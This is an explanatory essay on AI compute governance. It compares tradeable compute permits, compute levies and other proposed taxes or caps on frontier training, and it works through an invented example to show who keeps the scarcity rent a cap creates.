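# Tradeable compute permits or a compute levy: who keeps the money when frontier AI training is capped

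## Frontier compute, scarcity and the money a cap creates

Frontier compute is the computing power that companies use to train and develop the most capable AI models. It is expensive, and demand for it is growing fast. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some researchers and policy groups want governments to limit how much frontier compute anyone can use, because they think the most powerful models could become dangerous and because compute is easier to measure than most other inputs to a model.

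A state, a group of states or a treaty organisation (the "governing body") could limit compute in two ways. It could set a cap, a legal limit on the total compute that firms may use or build in a period, and issue tradeable permits that each give the right to one unit. Or it could charge a levy, a fixed sum on each unit, so that the higher price deters some users. Both instruments raise the price users pay for compute without raising the cost of supplying it, which creates a gap between price and cost that someone keeps.

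### What compute is and how people count it

"Compute" can mean the hardware itself or the amount of calculation it performs, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from a law and technology journal, compares the FLOP total to the distance a car travels. Training a large model takes so many operations that people write the number in powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

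Customers usually rent chips by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour, rather than by the FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that a training run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips that the industry uses as a yardstick. That is about 2,700 GPU-hours, so at the same rate a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 2.7 million. This is only a rough guide, because the rate varies with the chip model, the precision of the arithmetic and the time the chips spend waiting for data.

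European Union guidelines let developers estimate their training compute either by tracking the GPUs or by working from the model's architecture, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Tracking GPUs is attractive for a permit scheme because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out, compute providers could potentially verify how much a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets.

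What counts as training is less settled. A developer first runs experiments, then pre-trains the model on a very large dataset, then refines it (post-training), and finally uses it to answer users (inference). Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The definition makes a large difference to the size of the market under a cap. Epoch AI estimated that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on final runs alone would therefore leave most of the chips uncapped, while a cap on every GPU-hour would also cover inference.

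### Why limit it

The case starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Developers have acted on this pattern, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

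Practical abilities also rise with compute, but less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Critics argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Even if they are right, no one can confidently predict what a much larger model will be able to do before it is trained. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* give this as the reason for limiting compute, even though a limit on capabilities would be preferable.

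Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so a cap fixed in FLOP would permit more capable models each year. Erben and colleagues add that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, as developers spend more on reasoning at the time of use and on training data generated by other models. They still rate compute the best measure available before deployment, mainly for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny. Catching a harmless model is more serious under a cap than under a reporting rule, because the developer must buy a permit or forgo the training run, rather than just fill in forms.

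Most limits in current law or proposals are thresholds for a single model. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission. The draft agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, or from 270,000 to 270 million GPU-hours at the rate above.

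A threshold of this kind doesn't limit total compute, because a developer can train as many models below it as it can pay for, without buying a right to each extra GPU-hour. Caps and levies apply to the total, and a few writers have proposed them for AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes that companies buy and sell compute rights measured in FLOP. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, governments in the scenario auction permits for scarce automation capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens.

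### From chip maker to developer

Several firms can be involved in supplying the compute used to train a model. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells processors to the owner of a data centre, who provides the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider owns or leases data centres and rents out computing power to AI developers, sometimes through a broker that matches buyers with sellers or buys compute to resell. One company can fill several of these roles. Google owns data centres, rents out capacity and develops models, while OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Any cloud provider, reseller or broker between the governing body and the developer is an intermediary. The governing body has to choose which firm in this chain must pay the levy or hand in the permits. That firm, called the point of obligation,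 need not be the one that trains the model.

### An invented example

The figures that follow are an invented illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that users value compute according to

P = 12 − Q

where P is the price in dollars per GPU-hour and Q is the quantity in billions of GPU-hours a year. The first hours go to the most valuable projects, for which someone would pay nearly $12. Each further billion hours goes to a project worth a dollar less per hour. Supplying an hour costs $2, however many hours users want, and that $2 includes a normal return for the companies that supply it.

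Without a cap, competition holds the price at $2. Users buy until the next hour is worth $2 to them, so 12 − Q = 2 and Q = 10.

Now the governing body caps the total at 6 billion hours. At $2, users want more compute than the cap allows, so they bid the price up to 12 − 6 = $6, where they want exactly 6 billion hours. Each hour still costs $2 to supply, so it sells for $4 more than it costs, a total of $24 billion across the 6 billion hours.

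A levy of $4 an hour produces the same result by raising the price directly. The cost of supplying an hour plus the levy comes to $6, and at that price users again want 6 billion hours.

| Invented example, per year | No limit | Cap of 6 billion hours, or levy of $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Price to users, per GPU-hour | $2 | $6 |
| GPU-hours | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| Users' total spending | $20 billion | $36 billion |
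| Cost of supply | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| Gap between spending and cost | $0 | $24 billion |

Users spend $16 billion more and get 4 billion fewer hours. They lose more than the $24 billion, because some projects that were worth more than $2 an hour no longer happen. Those projects would have been worth another $8 billion to users beyond what the compute cost (half of $4 times 4 billion hours), and nobody collects that value. Whether the limit is worth it depends on how much danger it averts, which the example doesn't measure.

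Ten billion GPU-hours equals 1.14 million chips running nonstop for a year. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the use of about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that five leading developers together had around 6 million, so the hypothetical market is about the size of one large developer. The $2 cost is also roughly plausible. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October 2026, the hourly rate was $2.74 in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

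Those are prices, not costs, and their rise reflects a scarcity that the example leaves out. Compute was already scarce in 2026, with no cap anywhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the year's increase in GPU-hour prices at about 30%, most likely because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that bought its chips before such a rise gains from it even without a cap. In the example that gain is zero, because suppliers can always provide another hour for $2, so the whole $4 comes from the policy. In a real market, a cloud provider charging $6 could be gaining from both the cap and existing scarcity, and a governing body would have some trouble working out how much of the margin the cap had created.

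### Rent, and what is not rent

Economists call the $24 billion a scarcity rent, a term unrelated to renting chips. It is the gap between what users pay for each unit of a limited good and what that unit costs to supply, multiplied by the quantity sold. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, used the same diagram for pollution, with a flat cost curve and a sloping demand curve, to compare eight policies that all cut pollution by the same amount. In his simple model, all eight produced the same overall gain to society but differed in who gained and who lost, particularly in who got the rent.

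The cap creates this rent whether or not permits can be traded. Fullerton shows that ordering every firm to cut back produces the same rent as a permit market, because the firms' output becomes scarce and sells for more. A legislature can't abolish the rent by banning high prices either. In the invented example, if the law held the price of capped compute at $2 an hour, users would want 10 billion hours but only 6 billion would be available. Whoever allocated the compute would be giving away something worth $4 an hour, and applicants would spend up to that amount queueing or lobbying for it. Users would then bear the cost, and nobody would receive the money.

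Private rents can also do harm outside the market where they arise. Fullerton and Metcalf (2001) showed in *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions* that when a policy leaves scarcity rents in private hands, prices rise, wages buy less, and existing taxes on labour do more damage.

An intermediary's margin is a poor measure of the rent it collects, because part of the margin pays for work. A broker spends time finding a seller for a developer that needs ten thousand chips next month. A cloud provider borrows to buy hardware long before its customers have paid for it, and a reseller that signs a long contract takes the loss if prices fall. Payment for matching, financing or bearing risk is a cost of supply. One way to separate it from rent is to ask how much the payment could fall before the firm stopped doing the work or did less of it. That amount is rent.

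In the invented example, a permit is worth $4. A broker that buys it for $4.00, spends $0.10 finding a customer and resells it for $4.10 collects no rent, although $4.10 passes through its account. A broker that buys the permit for $1 in a preferential early sale, with the same search cost and resale price, collects $3 in rent.

Risk makes rent harder to identify. Suppose a broker pays $3 for a permit a year ahead, when the price is equally likely to end up at $2 or $4. If it ends up at $4, the broker's $1 profit looks like rent when that trade is viewed alone. But the broker was equally likely to lose $1, and would break even over many such trades. Adding up only the winning trades would therefore suggest a lot of rent where there was none.

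In the invented example, the developer pays $6 an hour under either permits or a levy, and $2 of that covers the supplier's costs. The other $4 could go to the governing body, as levy payments or permit auction proceeds, or stay with a cloud provider that received its permits free and still charges $6. How much of the $24 billion reaches the governing body under permits, how much under a levy, and does an intermediary between that body and the developer change the answer?

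## The permit and levy schemes proposed for compute

How the $24 billion is divided depends on what the governing body counts, which firm has to pay, and whether the body sells permits or gives them away. The invented example leaves these details out. Most of the schemes proposed for AI compute date from 2026, and they differ on all three points.

The schemes also differ in purpose. Some are meant to slow frontier development, which requires a price high enough, or a cap tight enough, to make developers give up projects. Others are meant to raise money from an industry that their proponents expect to keep growing, and a tax of that kind works best when it changes developers' behaviour as little as possible.

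### Permits

The largest permit scheme is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In its scenario, countries agree to confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones and to cap the number of chips and robots that companies build there. Companies need permits to build either. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, quotes passages from the scenario in which governments sell the permits to the highest bidder and holders can trade them freely.

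The scenario caps the United States at 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots in 2032. That is about 800 times the compute that five leading developers had at the end of 2025, so the cap limits growth without requiring cuts. Production can still grow fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox write that countries use the compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year.

In the scenario described in Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, most of the permit fees go to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend, which starts at $45,000 a person in 2032. Paying roughly 270 million adults would take about $12 trillion a year. Much of that money would probably come from robot permits rather than compute permits. A robot permit costs around $200,000 in the scenario, so selling 80 million of them would raise $16 trillion.

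Growiec and colleagues treat the plan as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income. They see one practical advantage in permits, which are harder to evade because the state gets its money before the hardware exists.

Because the permit covers building a chip rather than using it, cloud providers would be among the main buyers. Developers that rent compute from them would pay for the permits through the hourly rates they are charged. Selling permits to the highest bidder would also let brokers buy them to resell. Consumer chips would need no permit at first. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if their production looked set to reach about twice the current level, the plan would bring them under cap-and-trade or require a redesign that prevents their use in AI training.

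Plan A limits hardware regardless of its use. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Christoph suggested permits for training instead. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in each period. Developers would need tradeable permits for that compute. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Auction revenue could pay for audits and safety work in countries that lack them. Cloud providers would not hold permits, but Christoph points out that they already track use to the GPU-hour, which would make compliance easier to check.

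Risk weights loosen the cap as developers become safer, unless the regulator issues fewer permits to compensate. In the invented example, suppose the governing body auctions 6 billion permits and every developer qualifies for a weight of 0.75. The permits then cover 8 billion hours. Users pay $4 an hour, which is $2 above cost, so the auction raises $16 billion rather than $24 billion. The extra training may be worth the lost revenue if the safeguards work, but if the evaluators are too generous, the public gets more dangerous training and less money.

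Bornstein and Bedi's *AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes allowances only for the power that large AI companies use for inference. They leave out training because they fear that a cap on development would be unrealistic and would harm research. They want to cut emissions and give small, efficient companies something to sell. A company can sell any allowance it doesn't need or save it for a later year.

The allowances are free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them. Each company receives

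A = O × B × C

where O is its output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an adjustment that the governing body can lower, for instance after a violation.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model use less compute under this system, even though the allowances are free. Suppose a FLOP costs a company 1 to run, and the company could sell the allowance for that FLOP for 3. Using the allowance means giving up the sale, so the company acts as if the FLOP cost 4. If doubling compute halves its AI model's error, the company uses half as much compute as before.

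However, the proof treats the allowance as fixed, while the formula makes it grow with output. A company has less reason to cut back if it expects that using more compute this year will bring a bigger allowance later. Total compute isn't capped either, since every company can grow and receive more. The governing body collects only penalties.

These schemes are all still proposals, and no government appears to run a tradeable cap on AI training. In *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach (2023) found only isolated examples of tradeable permits outside environmental and natural-resource regulation, such as taxi licences and airport landing slots.

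### Taxes to raise revenue

Levies are closer than permits to becoming law. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's legislature has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It adds that Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

In a 2026 public finance paper that treats taxation as a way to raise revenue, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a tax on the stock of compute from a tax on its use. The first falls on GPUs and data centres, whether or not anyone is using them. The second falls on the services that AI provides, such as generated text and images. Korinek and Lockwood look more favourably on taxing use, with an exemption for business customers, according to Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. Albrecht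 notes that this would amount to a sales tax on consumer AI services. It would miss training entirely, because a developer that is training a model hasn't yet sold anything.

The same is true of a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text a model processes or generates for its users. In a position paper, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) recommend charging it at the point of sale and enforcing it through existing systems for monitoring compute. They want to protect tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers. Growiec and colleagues doubt it would work for long. In their model, AI software eventually becomes abundant while chips and robots remain scarce, so most income goes to the owners of the hardware and a token tax captures a shrinking share of it.

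Faivre and Cen consider two levies that would also reach training. One is a tax on purchases of data-centre compute, which the buyer would pay and the data-centre operator could collect. A company with its own data centres doesn't buy compute, so Google could avoid much of the tax, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent, would pay it. The governing body could charge for internal use too, but it would have to charge per hour, as in the invented example, because internal use has no price to take a percentage of.

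The other is a tax on the electricity and water that data centres use. Utilities already measure both, and the tax would cover every activity in the building. The operator would owe the tax and could add it to the prices that developers pay. Revenue from these taxes would go into the general budget unless the law reserved it for a specific purpose.

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper that Senator Ron Wyden's staff released in August 2026, proposes a tax on revenue instead. The firm that operates a data centre and can sell its services would pay a low single-digit percentage of its gross receipts. This would often be a cloud provider, which would owe the tax even if it leased the building. The staff also propose ending several tax breaks for new data centres and exempting part of the receipts of most data centres that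 contain equipment from before 2024.

To deal with companies that supply themselves, the white paper proposes that the tax authority estimate minimum receipts for the largest operators, based on the cost of hardware, rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin. The company would pay tax on that minimum or on its actual receipts, whichever was higher. The same rule would cover a data centre that sells more than half of its services to one very large customer, so a technology giant couldn't avoid the rule by renting a whole site instead of owning it.

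Brokers and resellers would not owe the tax unless they operated a data centre. If a data centre rented out an hour of compute for $2 and an unrelated reseller sold it on for $6, the operator would normally owe tax on only the $2. Wyden's staff have left the use of the revenue open for comment, though his priority is to help people harmed by the spread of AI.

A tax at this rate would barely reduce compute use. In the invented example, a 3% tax on receipts raises the price of an hour from $2 to about $2.06. Users buy 9.94 billion hours instead of 10 billion, and the government collects about $0.6 billion. The $4 levy, by comparison, cuts use by 40%. A receipts tax would also capture little of the scarcity rent if another law capped compute. If the cap raised the price to $6, the government would collect only 18 cents of the $4 gap between that price and the original $2.

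Alberta's levy is even milder. From 31 December 2026, data centres that connect to the province's grid and draw at least 75 megawatts face a 2% levy on their computer hardware, according to *Alberta confirms new AI data centre levy* (2025) by the Canadian law firm BLG. On an H100 worth $30,000, the levy is $600. Even if a data centre paid that every year, it would be about seven cents for each hour the chip could run. Companies can also deduct the full levy from their provincial corporate income tax, so a company with a large enough tax bill pays nothing extra. BLG points out that the levy is a real cost for companies that aren't yet profitable.

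### Limits to slow development

The blogger felipecalerof proposes combining caps with a tax in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026). Each AI company would have a yearly cap on the compute it uses for research and development. A tax would start below that cap, at a threshold high enough to spare small companies, and its rate would rise as use approached the cap. A separate cap would limit individual training runs.

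The research cap is there because a limit on single runs would not restrict the experiments that produce better algorithms. Final runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute. The run limit stops a company from using its whole research allowance on one huge model. A company could get a higher research cap by showing that it can manage the risks of faster progress.

The caps aren't tradeable. felipecalerof argues that cap-and-trade suits carbon better than compute, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a company emits it, while a FLOP in a frontier laboratory isn't equivalent to one in a startup. Trade would move compute to the highest bidder, which could be the company doing the most dangerous work. Christoph's risk weights would partly address this problem, but only if evaluators can tell how dangerous each developer is.

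Ruling out trade also changes who keeps the scarcity rent. If the limits in the invented example applied to each developer separately, suppliers could still provide more hours than developers were allowed to use, so competition would keep the rental price at $2. Developers would keep the scarcity rent left after the tax. Cloud providers would have little chance to collect it, because developers are responsible for the compute they rent as well as the compute they own. The government could spend the tax revenue on reducing risks.

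Enforcement would depend heavily on companies' own records. An auditor could estimate R&D compute by subtracting inference from the total, but felipecalerof acknowledges that a company might mislabel research as inference. Separate caps also give companies a reason to split themselves up, and the caps restrain the leaders while others catch up.

In July 2026, after that proposal appeared, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A week later, AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative domestic proposals that included a way to limit research without selling permits or charging a levy.

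Under this scheme, a frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and, for example, at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access would check these percentages. Companies would generally have to publish the code and results of their safety research, so a company that secretly used that compute to improve its models would be sharing the improvements with its competitors.

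Fixed shares don't limit total compute. A company could do one more hour of capabilities research by adding twenty hours of compute: fourteen for customers, five for safety and one for the research. At the invented example's cost of $2 an hour, and if customers paid for their own hours, the safety work would add $10 to the cost of each research hour. This is similar to a $10 levy, except that the company spends the money on safety research and the government receives none.

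The AI Futures Project prefers an international agreement but argues that the United States could act alone for a while. It puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

Another of its proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after the model finishes training. This rule could slow development without creating permits to auction.

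### Objections to taxing compute

Albrecht thinks a compute tax is about as bad as a tax can be. The main argument against it is Diamond and Mirrlees's result in public finance that governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods, because such taxes make production less efficient. Drug companies, banks and weather services all use compute, so a tax would raise costs for all of them. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

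That is a good reason not to fund public services with a heavy tax on all compute, but a much weaker one against a charge on dangerous training, because Diamond and Mirrlees did not consider activities that harm other people. Albrecht concedes that a compute tax may be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI, but also suggests that compute may benefit people who don't pay for it, for example when one company's experience makes chips cheaper for everyone, which could justify a subsidy. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous frontier training is, which tax theory can't settle.

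Albrecht notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. In the invented example, the $4 levy prevents projects worth $8 billion more than the cost of their compute. The equivalent loss from the 3% tax on receipts is about $2 million.

Albrecht also objects that data centres are capital, so if a government taxes them, investors build fewer and workers end up with lower wages. Growiec and colleagues view such taxes more favourably, because they expect chips and robots to become the main bottleneck in the economy and their owners to receive most of its income. But they assume in their model that people keep investing in both, which Albrecht doubts. The objection is much weaker under a binding cap, because the cap already limits how much compute companies can build or use, and selling the permits instead of giving them away doesn't lower that limit.

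Defining taxable compute is harder, because the same GPU can train a language model or render a video game. Albrecht expects companies to relabel their work if the definition is narrow, while a broad definition would tax anything with a processor. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing all the data-centre activity of any firm that markets an AI product. Wyden's staff would exempt small corporate IT departments. Rules like these can separate AI companies from most other businesses, but a levy on training alone would still need auditors to distinguish training from inference within a company.

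Companies could also move their training abroad. Albrecht mentions Canada and the Gulf states as possible destinations. Faivre and Cen agree that data-centre taxes create this incentive, and suggest that several jurisdictions adopt the tax together. The risk of relocation is one reason Plan A starts with an international agreement.

Finally, a compute tax may not raise much. Korinek, whom Albrecht quotes, expects only "a little bit of money". That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to fund a basic income soon, and Plan A's dividend depends on an economy with vastly more compute and robots than today's. The tax could much more easily pay for oversight. In the invented example, a levy of one cent an hour would raise about $100 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the government, was due to receive at most $10 million in the 2026 budget,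 according to Faivre and Cen.

| Scheme | Purpose | What counts | Who pays or holds permits | Permit issue or rate | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Slow AI development | Chips and robots built | Companies that build them; brokers could resell permits | Auction, then free trade | Mostly to citizens |
| Christoph's permits | Make training safer | Compute for high-stakes training, weighted by risk | Developers; cloud records help with checking | Auction, then trade | Audits and safety work |
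| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Cut energy use | Power used for inference | Large AI companies | Free, by output; companies can trade or save allowances | Companies keep the value |
| Irwin and colleagues' token tax | Raise revenue | Tokens sold | Customers, through the seller | Surcharge on use | Government |
| Faivre and Cen's compute-purchase tax | Raise revenue or reduce harm | Data-centre compute bought | Buyers; operators could collect it | Per hour or a share of the price | General budget unless the law reserves it |
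| Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's excise | Raise revenue | Data centres' gross receipts | Operators, including cloud providers | Low single-digit percentage | Undecided; Wyden favours people whom AI harms |
| Alberta's levy, as BLG describes it | Raise revenue | Hardware at large sites on the grid | Data centres | 2%, deductible from corporate tax | Province |
| felipecalerof's mixed scheme | Slow AI development | Each company's R&D compute | Developers, including for rented compute | Fixed caps with a rising tax below | Government, which could use it to reduce risks |
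| AI Futures Project's minimum shares | Slow AI development | How each company divides its compute | Developers | No permits or tax | No payment to government |

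## When a permit and a levy are equivalent, and who keeps the money

Permits and a levy lead to the same outcome if the governing body knows how much compute users want at each price, no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price, and nobody can use compute without paying. The levy has to equal the price at which the permits would trade.

### The same price, quantity and users

In the invented example, a developer that needs a permit for each hour pays $2 for the compute and some amount t for the permit. It runs a project only if an hour is worth at least 2 + t. Adding up all the projects that pass this test gives

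Q = 12 − (2 + t) = 10 − t

The governing body issues 6 billion permits, so t has to be $4. If permits cost $3, users would want 7 billion hours, and those left without a permit would offer more. If permits cost $5, users would want only 5 billion hours, and the owners of spare permits would drop their price.

Under a levy, the equation is the same, but the governing body chooses t and the users choose Q.

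The same projects also go ahead under either policy. Suppose one developer's next hour of compute is worth $7 to it and another's is worth $5. Compute costs $2 an hour, so a $4 levy raises the total to $6, and only the $7 project goes ahead. If permits trading at $4 replace the levy, and the developer with the $5 project already has one, it would gain $3 by using the permit but $4 by selling it. So it sells to the other developer, which still gains $1 after paying for the permit and the compute.

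The economist Alan Viard made the same point about carbon in Senate testimony that appears in Carbon Tax Center's *Some carbon tax advocates are serious* (2009). If permits trade at $20 a ton, a firm has a reason to make every cut that costs less than $20 a ton and none that costs more. A tax of $20 a ton has the same effect.

A permit and a levy would no longer be equivalent if some developers hid their compute. Those developers would stop buying permits, so the permit price would fall and honest developers would use more compute. The levy would stay at $4 however many developers cheated.

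The equivalence also holds only for a given limit, and the choice of instrument may affect how strict that limit is. In an experiment by Kim and Hirsch (2022), people negotiating a pollution policy agreed on stricter terms when it was framed as a tax than when it was framed as cap-and-trade.

### Why the first owner of a permit need not matter

According to *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing, Baumol and Oates showed in 1971 that a uniform pollution tax achieves a given cut at the lowest total cost, and Montgomery showed a year later that a permit market does too. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, also proved that the least-cost outcome doesn't depend on who receives the permits first. Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, restate the conditions that firms must minimise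 their costs and the permit market must be competitive. The regulator doesn't need to know any firm's costs.

A short piece of algebra shows why the first allocation drops out. Suppose a developer receives A free permits and uses q hours of compute, which are worth V(q) to it. If it needs more permits than it has, it buys them at price t, and if it has some left over, it sells them. Its gain is

V(q) − 2q − t(q − A)

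The developer does best by using compute until the next hour is worth 2 + t. The grant makes it richer by t × A whatever q it chooses. In the invented example, a developer with 100 million free permits is $400 million richer and uses the same amount of compute as it would without them.

Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins examined how far this "independence property" holds in practice in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011). They point out that the property is politically useful because a government can set the cap first and then let the legislature hand out permits to win support, without weakening the cap or making it more expensive to meet.

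The property can fail if trading is costly. Suppose the developer with the $5 project would have to spend $1.50 to find a buyer for its permit. Selling would then leave it with only $2.50, so it would keep the permit and run the project, even though another developer could put the permit to better use. If a broker could find the buyer for $0.10, the trade would go ahead.

Hahn and Stavins also list market power, uncertainty, grants that depend on what a firm does later, rules that treat some firms differently, and firms that don't minimise their costs. That last problem could be serious for AI, because a developer racing a rival might refuse to sell it permits even at a good price. Hahn and Stavins reviewed real programmes and found support for the property in some but not all of them.

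RECLAIM, a permit market for air pollution in Southern California, assigned firms at random to different allocation cycles, which allowed one of the cleaner tests of the theory. In *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, Fowlie and Perloff used the random assignment to see whether firms that received more permits also polluted more. They detected no effect, which fits the theory, although they could have missed a small one.

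Location complicates pollution permits because smoke does more harm in some places than in others. Montgomery's result holds in full when each permit covers pollution at a particular place, but a factory then needs permits for every place its smoke reaches. Krupnick and colleagues expected this to be a lot of work for firms, though they thought brokers might help. Montgomery also considered permits for emissions at the source, with a ban on any trade that worsened the air anywhere. Under that rule, the market reached the lowest cost only from certain starting allocations. Krupnick and colleagues showed that this problem disappears if trades only have to keep the air within the legal standard.

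A compute cap avoids this difficulty as long as every GPU-hour counts the same. The difficulty would return if the governing body shared felipecalerof's view that compute is more dangerous in some companies than in others, and blocked every trade that moved compute to a riskier company. Some developers would then hold permits they wanted to sell but couldn't, and the initial allocation would partly determine who trains.

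### The parallel with tariffs and import quotas

An import quota makes foreign goods scarcer and raises their price at home above the world price. Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1965 that, if every market is competitive, a tariff equal to the difference leads to the same level of imports.

The equivalence fails under monopoly. Suppose one company makes all of a country's steel. Under a tariff, it loses customers to imports if it raises its price too far, but once a quota is full, no more imports can come in, so it can charge more. Bhagwati added the case of a single foreign supplier in *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968). That supplier can raise its price until customers want no more than the quota allows. It then collects the whole price gap, so an import licence is worth nothing. Under a compute cap, a single cloud provider could make permits worthless in the same way, by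 raising its price.

Monopoly can also make the price depend on who receives the money. Sweeney, Tower and Willett (1977) found that giving a domestic monopolist the import licences or the tariff revenue could raise or lower what consumers pay, whereas under competition it would only make the recipient richer.

Krishna and Tan (2007) show in *Trade Policy with Heterogeneous Traders* that the equivalence can fail even when middlemen are competitive. In their model, a trader pays a fixed cost to enter the business, learns what one unit would cost it abroad, and then decides whether to import it. When the government imposes a quota and sells the licences, traders earn less and some leave. Imports then cost more to obtain, so the price of a licence falls until the remaining traders can cover their costs.

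A tariff doesn't adjust like this. If the government sets it equal to the licence price on the first day, more traders leave than under the quota, and imports end up lower. The two policies match only if the tariff equals the licence price after traders have finished entering and leaving. A governing body that set its levy at the price from the first permit auction could therefore restrict compute more than it meant to. The model describes many small traders, so it fits small compute resellers much better than it fits Amazon or Microsoft.

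### Who keeps the $24 billion

Under competition, the governing body can decide how much compute is used separately from who gets the money. If it auctions the permits in the invented example, it receives the whole $24 billion. The result is the same whether developers or cloud providers buy the permits. A developer that buys its own permits pays $4 to the governing body and $2 to the cloud provider. If the cloud provider buys them instead, it pays the $4 and charges the developer $6.

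If developers receive the permits free, they pay $2 an hour for compute and keep the $24 billion. Some sell permits to others, but those payments stay among developers. If cloud providers receive the permits free, developers pay $6 an hour and the providers keep the $24 billion.

| Invented example, per year | $4 levy | Auctioned permits | Free permits for developers | Free permits for cloud providers |
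|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour, including the permit or levy | $6 | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Governing body receives | $24 billion | $24 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud providers gain | $0 | $0 | $0 | $24 billion |
| Developers lose, compared with no limit | $32 billion | $32 billion | $8 billion | $32 billion |

A cloud provider charges for its permits even when it got them free, because it could sell them instead. Renting out an hour for $5 would earn it $3 after costs, but it could sell the permit for $4. Competitors can't undercut it for long, because providers together can supply only 6 billion hours and users want more than that at any price below $6. European power companies also raised their prices when they received free carbon permits.

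A ban on selling permits wouldn't change this, since the provider could still rent its hours to the highest bidder. Developers would pay less if a long contract had fixed their price before the cap, or if providers expected to receive more permits next year by serving more customers now.

Companies often ask for free permits as compensation. In the example, developers have a strong case, because an auction costs them $32 billion, which is more than all the permits are worth. Cloud providers have no case, because they earn a normal return with or without the cap. Real providers that already own chips could lose income if a cap left some chips idle. A limited number of free permits would make up for that loss, and any more would be a gift.

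An auction lets the governing body decide who to compensate and use the rest of the money to lower other taxes. *Do U.S. Policy Makers Have Better Alternatives to Cap and Trade*, a chapter in a 2010 book, treats this as essential to the case for carbon pricing. Whether permits and taxes cost society less than ordinary regulation can depend on whether the government collects the money and uses it well.

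### Permits given by output

The algebra above assumes that a company can't change the size of its grant. That isn't true in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, where allowances grow with output. Fischer (2001), in *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, writes a company's profit per unit of output under this kind of allocation as

P − c − γ(μ − e)

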